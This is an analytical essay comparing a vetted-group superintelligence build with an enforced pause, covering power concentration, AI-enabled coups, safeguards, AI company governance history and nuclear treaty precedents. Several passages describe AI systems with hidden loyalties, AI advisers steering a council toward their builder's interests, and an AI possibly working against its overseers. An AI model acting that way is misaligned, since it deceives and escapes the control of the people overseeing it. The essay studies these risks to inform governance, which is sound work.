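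The third way is exclusive access. A few people have much stronger AI than anybody else and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, until they are powerful enough to take over. They might hack the army's AI systems to disable them or turn them against the government. This route is hard to police because most of the early steps, such as making money and winning political allies, are legal.

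A few people might seize power without anything that looks like a coup. Suppose a company that produces 1% of the world's output doubles its production every year while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. It would produce more than half of the total in seven years and 99% in fourteen. Hadshar considers this kind of takeover possible but lists several complications, including that the company would have to keep a monopoly and that governments would have years to tax it or break it up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a quieter version in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear about both.

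### What a vetted-group build makes easier

The plan for a vetted group deliberately creates the exclusive access that is a danger in an open race. The group is supposed to have the strongest AI, keep others from getting it and stay ahead long enough to make it safe. Its members may never misuse that position, but they could reach it without doing anything suspicious.

Secrecy also makes it easier to give an AI hidden loyalties, because fewer people see the training data and could notice tampering. A secretive group with six embedded evaluators is safer in this respect than one with none, but much less safe than an industry in which competitors examine each other's products.

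In a vetted-group build, the AI is supposed to obey the overseers, so its open loyalty is to them. *AI 2027*, a scenario, describes a similar committee of ten company executives and government officials. They must decide whether to freeze an AI that may be working against them. If that AI were obedient, the same ten people could use it against everyone else.

Overseers may also lose control to the company they oversee. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the American government merges all the country's AI projects under a nine-seat council. The leading company gets only three seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Its AIs draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, and the council ends up doing what the company wants even though the company has no majority. The scenario is simplified, but a real panel could realistically lose its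 independence in the same way if it relied for information on an AI that favoured the company that built it.

These dangers vary with the kind of group building the AI. A company has no army, so to seize power it would probably need either an enormous lead or AI with hidden loyalties. A national project has an army, a police force and the power to tax as well as the strongest AI, so AI that is openly loyal to those in charge is the greater danger. An international project is harder for one person to capture because its members watch each other, but they could still agree to dominate everyone outside it.

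### The case for a chosen few

An open race may also end with one winner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether AI might improve itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without anyone planning it. If that is likely, the choice is between a few people selected for their restraint and the few who finish first.

A chosen group might well be safer than an open race. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of producing a single dominant winner, and otherwise several developers keep each other in check. If the chosen group is certain to dominate once it succeeds, it is the better choice only if it is less than half as likely as the race's winner to abuse its power. Careful selection could achieve that. But if a race has only a 10% chance of producing a single winner, the group has to be less than a tenth as likely to abuse its power,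 and nobody knows how to select people that well.

Hadshar gives other reasons why concentrated power might be tolerable. A sole developer would have no competitive pressure to cut corners. If only one actor had dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to get help with biological weapons. If one country held all the power, there could be no great-power war. Rulers who were completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. They might also have taken power reluctantly, because the alternative was a race to build unsafe AI.

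She is right to find these arguments plausible but not very convincing. Rulers who no longer fear anybody also have no reason to keep their promises. Competition to become the sole power could start a war or encourage reckless development. Even kind rulers could make their moral blind spots permanent, as she illustrates by imagining that the Romans or the Victorians had done so. Material comfort would make that easier to bear but would not make up for it.

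The best version of a chosen group is probably a coalition that limits its own power from the start. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours a coalition of democracies under explicitly temporary arrangements. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that they will keep their sovereignty. The series' main proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have real influence over a few decisions.

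Letting partners vote on a limited list of decisions is more feasible than giving every member a veto over everything. Whether it would prevent abuse depends on which decisions are on the list. If the partners could block any military or police use of the strongest AI, their votes would matter a great deal. If they voted only on budgets and membership, the United States would have nearly the same power as if it had built the AI alone. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options, though concentration of power is one of his main hesitations.

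### The power created by enforcing a pause

Enforcing a pause could also concentrate power, even though a pause that held would prevent anyone from ruling with a superintelligence. David Schneider-Joseph, who blogs as thedavidsj, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and because so much depends on computers. He sees a substantial risk of permanent authoritarian rule, especially if governments set up such controls while democracy is already declining.

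Schneider-Joseph rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium that people who favour controls often make. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station isn't making bombs without monitoring the people who use its electricity. An AI chip can do almost anything a computer can do, so inspectors who want to rule out dangerous uses have to look at the harmless ones as well. Schneider-Joseph, who helped to advise the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses without invading everybody else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He still supports some export controls, and rules that require sellers to know who their customers are.

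Schneider-Joseph's objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. At first, the MIRI treaty would cover only clusters that few people could afford, so most people would never meet an inspector. Within a few years, as the threshold for coverage fell, inspectors would be looking for individual chips. He thinks the risks from heavy controls are probably much greater than the risks they would prevent, but he doesn't estimate either.

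Carlsmith supports restraint, but his greatest worry about it is how it might concentrate power. He expects controls on compute to be somewhat frightening, and the surveillance needed to rule out secret research to be far more so. He is most concerned about plans in which one country gains military supremacy, perhaps with AI, and uses it to make everyone else stop. He would worry even if that country were a democracy.

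A pause could also help keep power dispersed. It would give legislatures time to pass laws, and courts time to decide what an official may ask an AI to do. But Carlsmith warns that delay helps alignment more reliably than it helps politics, because researchers seldom forget what they have learned, while the distribution of power can get worse during the delay.

### Forbidding a technology and owning it

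An agency that can forbid AI training could do plenty of harm. It could sell licences, ruin a company that had supported the opposition, or search a newspaper's computers on the pretext of looking for an illegal model. But to take over a country, it would still need soldiers and officials to obey it, and they could refuse. The owners of a superintelligence might not need them, which is the main reason to consider owning one more dangerous than having the power to forbid AI training.

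The difference largely disappears if the enforcer keeps an AI project of its own, as MAGIC would. A country that forced the rest of the world to stop could also keep one in secret. It would know where the chips were, have the power to seize them and be the first to gain if the pause ended. Under a treaty between rivals, each side has a strong motive to catch the other running a secret project.

| Arrangement | Who has the strongest AI | Who could still resist an abuse |
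|---|---|---|
| Open race, several developers level | Several companies | Rivals with similar AI |
| Open race, one runaway winner | The winner | Possibly nobody |
| Vetted company | The company and its overseers | The state, unless it relies on the company's AI |
| Vetted national project | A government that also has an army | Courts, voters and staff, for as long as the government needs them |
| Pause under a treaty between rivals | Nobody above the cap, unless somebody cheats | The other side's inspectors, and the enforcers' own staff |
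| Pause enforced by one dominant country | That country, if it exempts itself | Its own courts, voters and staff |

Someone who mainly fears a seizure of power should therefore prefer a treaty that rivals enforce on each other to a vetted national project, at least for the few years in which limits on large data centres are enough. A pause that one country imposes by force is harder to defend, and could be worse than a well-designed international project, because it creates a dominant power without giving anyone else a vote.

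### One Western project or several

If the West builds advanced AI, it has to choose between one project and several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares their effects on racing, security and power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. But regulation could reduce that race without a merger, and competition has benefits, since companies examine each other's products and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Combining all the West's chips might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and the merged Western project might be slower and more bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would also find it harder to pause at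 the crucial moment.

Security is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and China would probably attack it sooner and with more effort.

The effect of a single project on power is clearer. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A monopoly would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because the president could pay much more attention to one project than to five.

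Forethought concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. This conclusion relies partly on the researchers' view that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. People who think the chance is 50% could accept all the reasoning about power and still want one project, if they believed it would be more careful. The conclusion could also be wrong if the government can protect one project from spies but not several, or if it is very bad at regulating competing companies.

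Having several projects protects against abuse only if they are nearly equal in capability. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of having a leader who would try to seize power. With one project, there is a 5% chance of an attempt, and with five there is a 23% chance of at least one. If an attempt by a sole project would succeed half the time, five projects are safer only if their rivalry cuts each attempt's chance of success to below about 10%. That seems achievable when the others have AI of similar strength, but not when the leading project is a year ahead. Having more projects also raises the chance that somebody builds a misaligned AI, and a rival can't always undo that.

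Forethought suggests keeping the projects close in capability by making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At recent rates of growth, that would limit its lead to about ten months. It would also limit the time a careful leader could spend on safety, and every sale would create another copy that a spy could steal.

A merger into a single project isn't inevitable, either. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, there is room for a second developer. Forethought thinks how well the projects are set up matters more than how many there are. A central project could, for example, do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

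### Safeguards and how they fail

Forethought's researchers ask what would stop a central project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". Any safeguard has to work before the project gains that power, while the people it restrains still need other people's cooperation.

The most basic safeguard is to separate the power to approve AI from the power to use it. America's aviation regulator can ground airliners, but it doesn't build or fly them. Carlsmith thinks an AI regulator could work the same way within one country, examining each company's safety case while the companies kept competing. If a vetted group built superintelligence, the people who could stop the project would have no say in what its AI did, and a separate body, answerable to the public, would decide how to use it.

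The split fails if the same president can dismiss both bodies. Oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power may also make it easier for officials to do so. Between countries, it is hard to find a neutral regulator. An international body might have to see how an American model was trained in order to judge it, and the Americans would assume that anything its Chinese staff saw would reach Beijing. The Chinese would assume the same about its American staff.

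Another safeguard is a published set of rules for the AI's behaviour. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers prohibit their systems from helping with a coup and enforce the prohibition. An AI that put the law above its commander's orders would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for loopholes, but the owners could still train a second version without the rules, or change them during an emergency.

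The law's requirements can also be unclear. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and Yoon insisted that he had used the power properly. An army of law-abiding AIs would have had to decide that night whether he was right. The rule also complicates alignment. Developers want AI that accepts correction from its overseers, and an AI that sometimes disobeys them for good constitutional reasons would be harder to distinguish from one that disobeys because its aims are wrong.

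Logs would help people outside the project notice abuse. Courts and legislatures could have access to a record of every important instruction given to the strongest AI, with copies stored where the project couldn't alter them. The prospect of a trial would deter some officials, but it would have much less effect on any who expected to control the judges by then. Officials could also declare the records secret, and nobody could read the instructions given to millions of AI agents without using another AI to search them.

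Investigators should not have to rely on AI supplied by the people they are investigating, which is one reason to share access to the strongest systems. Hadshar would share them widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that one government couldn't switch off everybody else's AI.

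Sharing a model conflicts with keeping its dangerous capabilities secret. A model that helps a legislature uncover a plot might also help a terrorist make a virus, so each extra user adds some risk. Sharing may also protect less than it appears to, because if five agencies use different products built on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all five. A vetted group with a lead of a few months will also be reluctant to share anything that could leak to a rival.

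Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard to write down. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which end a power automatically unless somebody renews it, to stop the bodies that enforce a pause from becoming permanent. Intelsat, an international satellite organization, is an encouraging example. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States about 61% of the votes, and they aimed to replace them by 1970. The permanent agreements did not take effect until 1973, but they capped any member's share at 40%. The United States gave up its majority, though it was only sharing control of satellites, and its partners could have built their own.

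An expiry date is a weaker limit when the person who holds the power can also renew it. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 needs renewal by the president every year, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. Extending a superintelligence project past its expiry date should require a vote by people who don't control the project, and a failed vote should shut something down. For example, the project's chips could stop working unless several governments reauthorised them every month. That would work only as long as the project couldn't get chips anywhere else.

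## Whether the arrangement survives money, politics and time

People usually write the rules for a dangerous project before they know how hard the rules will be to keep. Later an investor wants a return, a rival catches up or a new government takes office, and somebody proposes changing them. This has happened to two AI companies, the builders of the atomic bomb and several treaties that resemble a pause.

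### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

That lasted a little over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

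The non-profit's directors still had the final legal say. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The staff revolt that brought him back was partly about loyalty, but his departure also threatened an upcoming employee share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, had prompted the dismissal. The directors were therefore not trying to stop a dangerous model, but the outcome is still discouraging. If directors can't enforce a dismissal when they think the chief executive has misled them, they will struggle to enforce one over a risk that most of the staff don't believe in.

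Investors then pressed for a new structure. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. In October, the business removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares.

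Earlier proposals would have left OpenAI's foundation mainly giving out grants. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing the restructuring, obtained conditions. Under the agreement with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its safety committee can also halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe to release.

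The foundation also has a strong financial reason not to halt a release. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the chair of the safety committee does not.

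### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids that conflict of interest because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees' power over the board was to grow over time.

Critics worried about the shareholders' right to change the trust, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026. One of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty then, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's three directors therefore couldn't outvote the other three, who included Amodei and his sister Daniela.

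Anthropic then went public, announcing on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers got very little control, because a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

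This protects Anthropic from a shareholder revolt, but the company still needs money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff could therefore help overrule the trustees by voting, while OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to get their way. That would be a serious weakness if the trustees tried to stop a popular chief executive.

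The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy either, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They act mainly by choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

The founders' control starts to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust will matter more at that point, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

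In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Some early evidence came on 30 November, ten days after the share sale closed, when Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Mowshowitz had expected less, because he read the filing as ruling out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry joined in. The pause is a good sign about the people now in charge, but it is weaker evidence about the structure, since the people who chose the pause can also end it.

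### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, it would "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's early changes to its rules were small. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter safeguards to a model, it decided that the security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. There were arguments for both changes, since rushing makes tests worse and a determined insider is very hard to stop. But both also made the rules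 easier to keep.

The large change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, and by the time longer studies were finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
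- The highest safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. They could require defences against the most capable states, which no company can build alone.

Anthropic deserves some credit for saying openly that it wouldn't define the higher levels loosely just to be sure of meeting them. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and replaced some hard commitments with public goals on which it grades itself. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

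People disagree about whether this broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite defends the change, pointing out that the old policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic in the discussion of the post answers that Anthropic's staff had never described the commitment as conditional on rivals, and that the policy could easily have included that condition explicitly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word.

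The promise's wording allowed Anthropic to drop it, though most outsiders didn't expect that to happen. For anyone judging a vetted group, the timing is more worrying than the wording, because Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was becoming likely to matter. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

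Later changes have gone in both directions. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. By July the policy had been through nine versions in under three years, five of them since February. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence but makes it hard for an overseer to hold the company to any commitment.

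OpenAI has a similar exit clause. Since April 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful of the leading companies would set the standard for the rest.

### The Franck Report

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. The work sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

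James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on the condition that he could give his views on the bomb's use to somebody at the top of the government if the United States was about to get it before anyone else. On 11 June 1945 he and six colleagues signed a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race, in which other countries might catch up in three or four years.

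Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. The committee advising Stimson had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb on Japan without warning. On 16 June its four scientific advisers wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman drafted by Leo Szilard, who had also signed the Franck Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

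The forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. The advice is harder to judge, because Truman's advisers were weighing it against the deaths they expected if the war went on. An elected government also had a better claim to decide than seven scientists did. But the scientists had worked on the bomb because of a danger that no longer existed, and by the time they objected, the government didn't need their consent. AI researchers who join a vetted group to beat a careless rival could end up in the same position if the rival drops out.

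Official advisers had little more influence. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, a panel chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it anyway in January 1950, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition.

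### The Baruch Plan

Some supporters of a vetted group hope the winner will offer to share control once it is safely ahead. The United States tried this in 1946. A report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, written with much help from Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors wouldn't have to guess what a nation's dangerous plant was for, because it would be illegal for a nation to run one.

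Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the new system was working.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse:

- It would have to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only bombs.
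- Without a veto, it would be at the mercy of a United Nations in which most members sided with the Americans.
- Inspectors would travel through a country that Stalin kept closed to foreigners.
- American scientists would still know how to make a bomb if the agreement collapsed, and Soviet scientists would not.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that every country ban the bomb, destroy its stock within three months, and discuss enforcement afterwards. The United States would then have given up its bombs with no means of checking on anyone else. Each government had proposed an order of events that was safe for itself. The United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement.

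A fairer offer might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans proposed. Still, the episode counts against Aschenbrenner's idea of building a lead and then negotiating from strength, because the American monopoly made the American promise hard to believe. Control is easier to agree on before anyone has a finished weapon to give up, which favours negotiating a pause now over offering to share a superintelligence later. The parties to a pause would still have to settle who opens their data centres first.

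### Changes of government and of loyalty

A newly elected president can undo oversight in a day. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and needed no approval from Congress or the courts.

Governments can also punish a company for its restraint. Early in 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a court ruling of 27 August that found the designation was unlawful retaliation. A president could go further and take over the project. In April 1952 Truman seized most of America's steel mills to keep them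 running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them eight weeks later. Courts do offer protection, but a seizure of that length would take up much of a three-month lead.

Overseers' priorities can change even if nobody replaces them. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, set up in 1946, the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics complained for years that the commission put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The overseers of a vetted group would face similar but stronger pressure to put progress ahead of safety, because they would have been told that the world depends on their project finishing first, and every decision to stop would seem to help somebody worse.

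### Pauses under the same pressures

Pauses depend on politicians too, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a close precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It had prepared during the moratorium, and the Americans were not ready to respond on the same scale.

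The narrower treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. It still allowed underground tests, whose detection was disputed. None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since, but they kept improving their weapons through underground tests, so the treaty limited fallout much more than it limited the arms race.

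The best example of a lasting restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Inspectors check that members aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and members get access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also rely on a powerful ally for protection. In the 1970s the United States used that dependence to make South Korea and Taiwan give up work towards a bomb. Inspections have sometimes failed badly, as when Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991.

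Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only one more day to leave. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than three years to respond but failed to stop it. A country that still had its chips when it left an AI treaty could start a large training run within days.

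The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, much as MAGIC, the proposed ban, would authorise one builder. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but more than fifty years later they all still have their weapons. The weaker members have mostly kept their promises, because inspectors check compliance and allies reward it, but nobody can enforce the promise made by the strongest members. A vetted group that promises to share its power after building superintelligence would be making the same kind of promise.

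The ban on biological weapons went much worse. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and most countries later joined a convention that opened for signature in 1972 but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

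A pause on AI would have parts that resemble each of these treaties. A limit on large training runs has a fair chance of lasting for some years, because large data centres are about as hard to hide as nuclear plants. Research on algorithms is about as easy to hide as research on germs, so a ban on it could easily end up like the biological weapons convention, with the careful countries obeying it while someone else runs a large secret programme.

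### What separates the promises that held

| Promise | Who could drop it | Could outsiders see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would not need to make money (2015) | OpenAI alone | Yes | OpenAI dropped it in 2019 |
| The non-profit would control OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to two states' review | Yes | It survived the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic would pause if safeguards fell behind (2023) | Anthropic alone | Partly | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |
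| Three countries would stop nuclear tests (1958) | Any of the three, without notice | Mostly | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| No nuclear tests in the atmosphere (1963) | Any member, on three months' notice | Yes | The three original members have kept it |
| Most countries would not build nuclear weapons (1970) | Any member, on three months' notice | Usually | Nearly all have kept it |
| No biological weapons (1972) | Any member, on three months' notice | Rarely | The Soviet Union broke it for about two decades |

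It helped when outsiders could see a breach, but that wasn't enough, since everybody could see OpenAI turning into a business. It mattered more whether an outsider had both the power to intervene and a reason to. California's attorney general had both, and so did the United States when its allies considered building nuclear weapons. Users and commentators who disliked Anthropic's rewrite could only complain.

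Promises also lasted longer when keeping them required little sacrifice. The 1963 treaty still let governments test underground. Anthropic kept its promise to introduce stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it could do alone at a reasonable cost, and dropped the commitments it expected to be very expensive or impossible to meet. This suggests that a promise to stop just short of superintelligence would be less likely to last, because stopping then would mean giving up more than at any earlier point.

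A vetted company could do better than Anthropic or OpenAI has so far. It could put its stopping rule into a contract or a law that it can't amend, and give the power to enforce it to a body with no shares in the company and no hope of a job there. Governments could still change the law. A treaty between rivals is stronger in this respect, because each side wants the other to keep its word, but it has to last much longer. An arrangement with a 10% chance of breaking down each year has a 73% chance of surviving three years, which might be enough for a company to finish building, but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

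The breakdown of a pause would be the less serious of the two failures, though, because governments can try to agree on another one, as they did after 1961. They may not get a second chance if a group abandons its limits after it has built a superintelligence.

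## Comparing the two options with numbers

A pause can break down, and a vetted group can lose control of its AI or abuse it. Choosing between the two options means estimating how likely each failure is. Nobody can measure those probabilities, but writing down estimates shows which disagreements change the answer. The first thing to estimate is how much safer a delay would make AI, since a pause that made it no safer would be pointless even if everyone obeyed it.

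### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives, and deliberately leaves out future generations.

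He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

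The model gets more useful when people can choose the date, because safety research reduces the risk while they wait. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then 8.1 months. Bostrom's formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (one in 40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (one in 1,400, or 0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). The formula gives a risk of 18.6%. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch, so the loss is also about two points. From then on, the loss from waiting is greater than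 the gain.

If the risk starts at 50%, the launch point is the same and takes 9.4 years to reach. The wait is shorter if research is very slow or very fast. With the same starting risk and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom would launch at once because waiting would reduce the risk so little. At 90% a year, he would wait only 1.7 years because researchers would have removed nearly all the risk by then.

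He then supposes that people care less about the distant future, and so give less weight to centuries of extra life. A 3% yearly discount lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero. Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have raises it to 1.1 years. In this example, the best wait never reaches three years.

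Bostrom's most relevant result for a vetted group comes from letting the speed of safety research vary. He expects research to move at a moderate pace until developers have a system capable of the final step, and then very fast, because researchers can study that system and use it in their work. In one version, research cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. The risk would roughly halve in the first 16 months. If such a system existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause would last those 16 months and end when research slowed to the 5% rate. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

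This is close to Alexander's fallback plan, and Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead on a pause, partly because this needs no new enforcement agency. But a three-month lead would cover only most of the fast first phase, which at these rates would reduce a 20% risk to about 15%. Reaching 10% would take another year, and so probably an agreement with rivals. Bostrom also assumed these rates rather than measuring them. If research on the finished system went no faster than research on its predecessors, there would be little reason to hurry towards the most dangerous point before stopping.

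### Objections to the model

The most serious objection is that extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Bostrom spent much of his career arguing that this matters enormously. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Even this small concern for people not yet born overturns the advice to hurry. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and life expectancy is still 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

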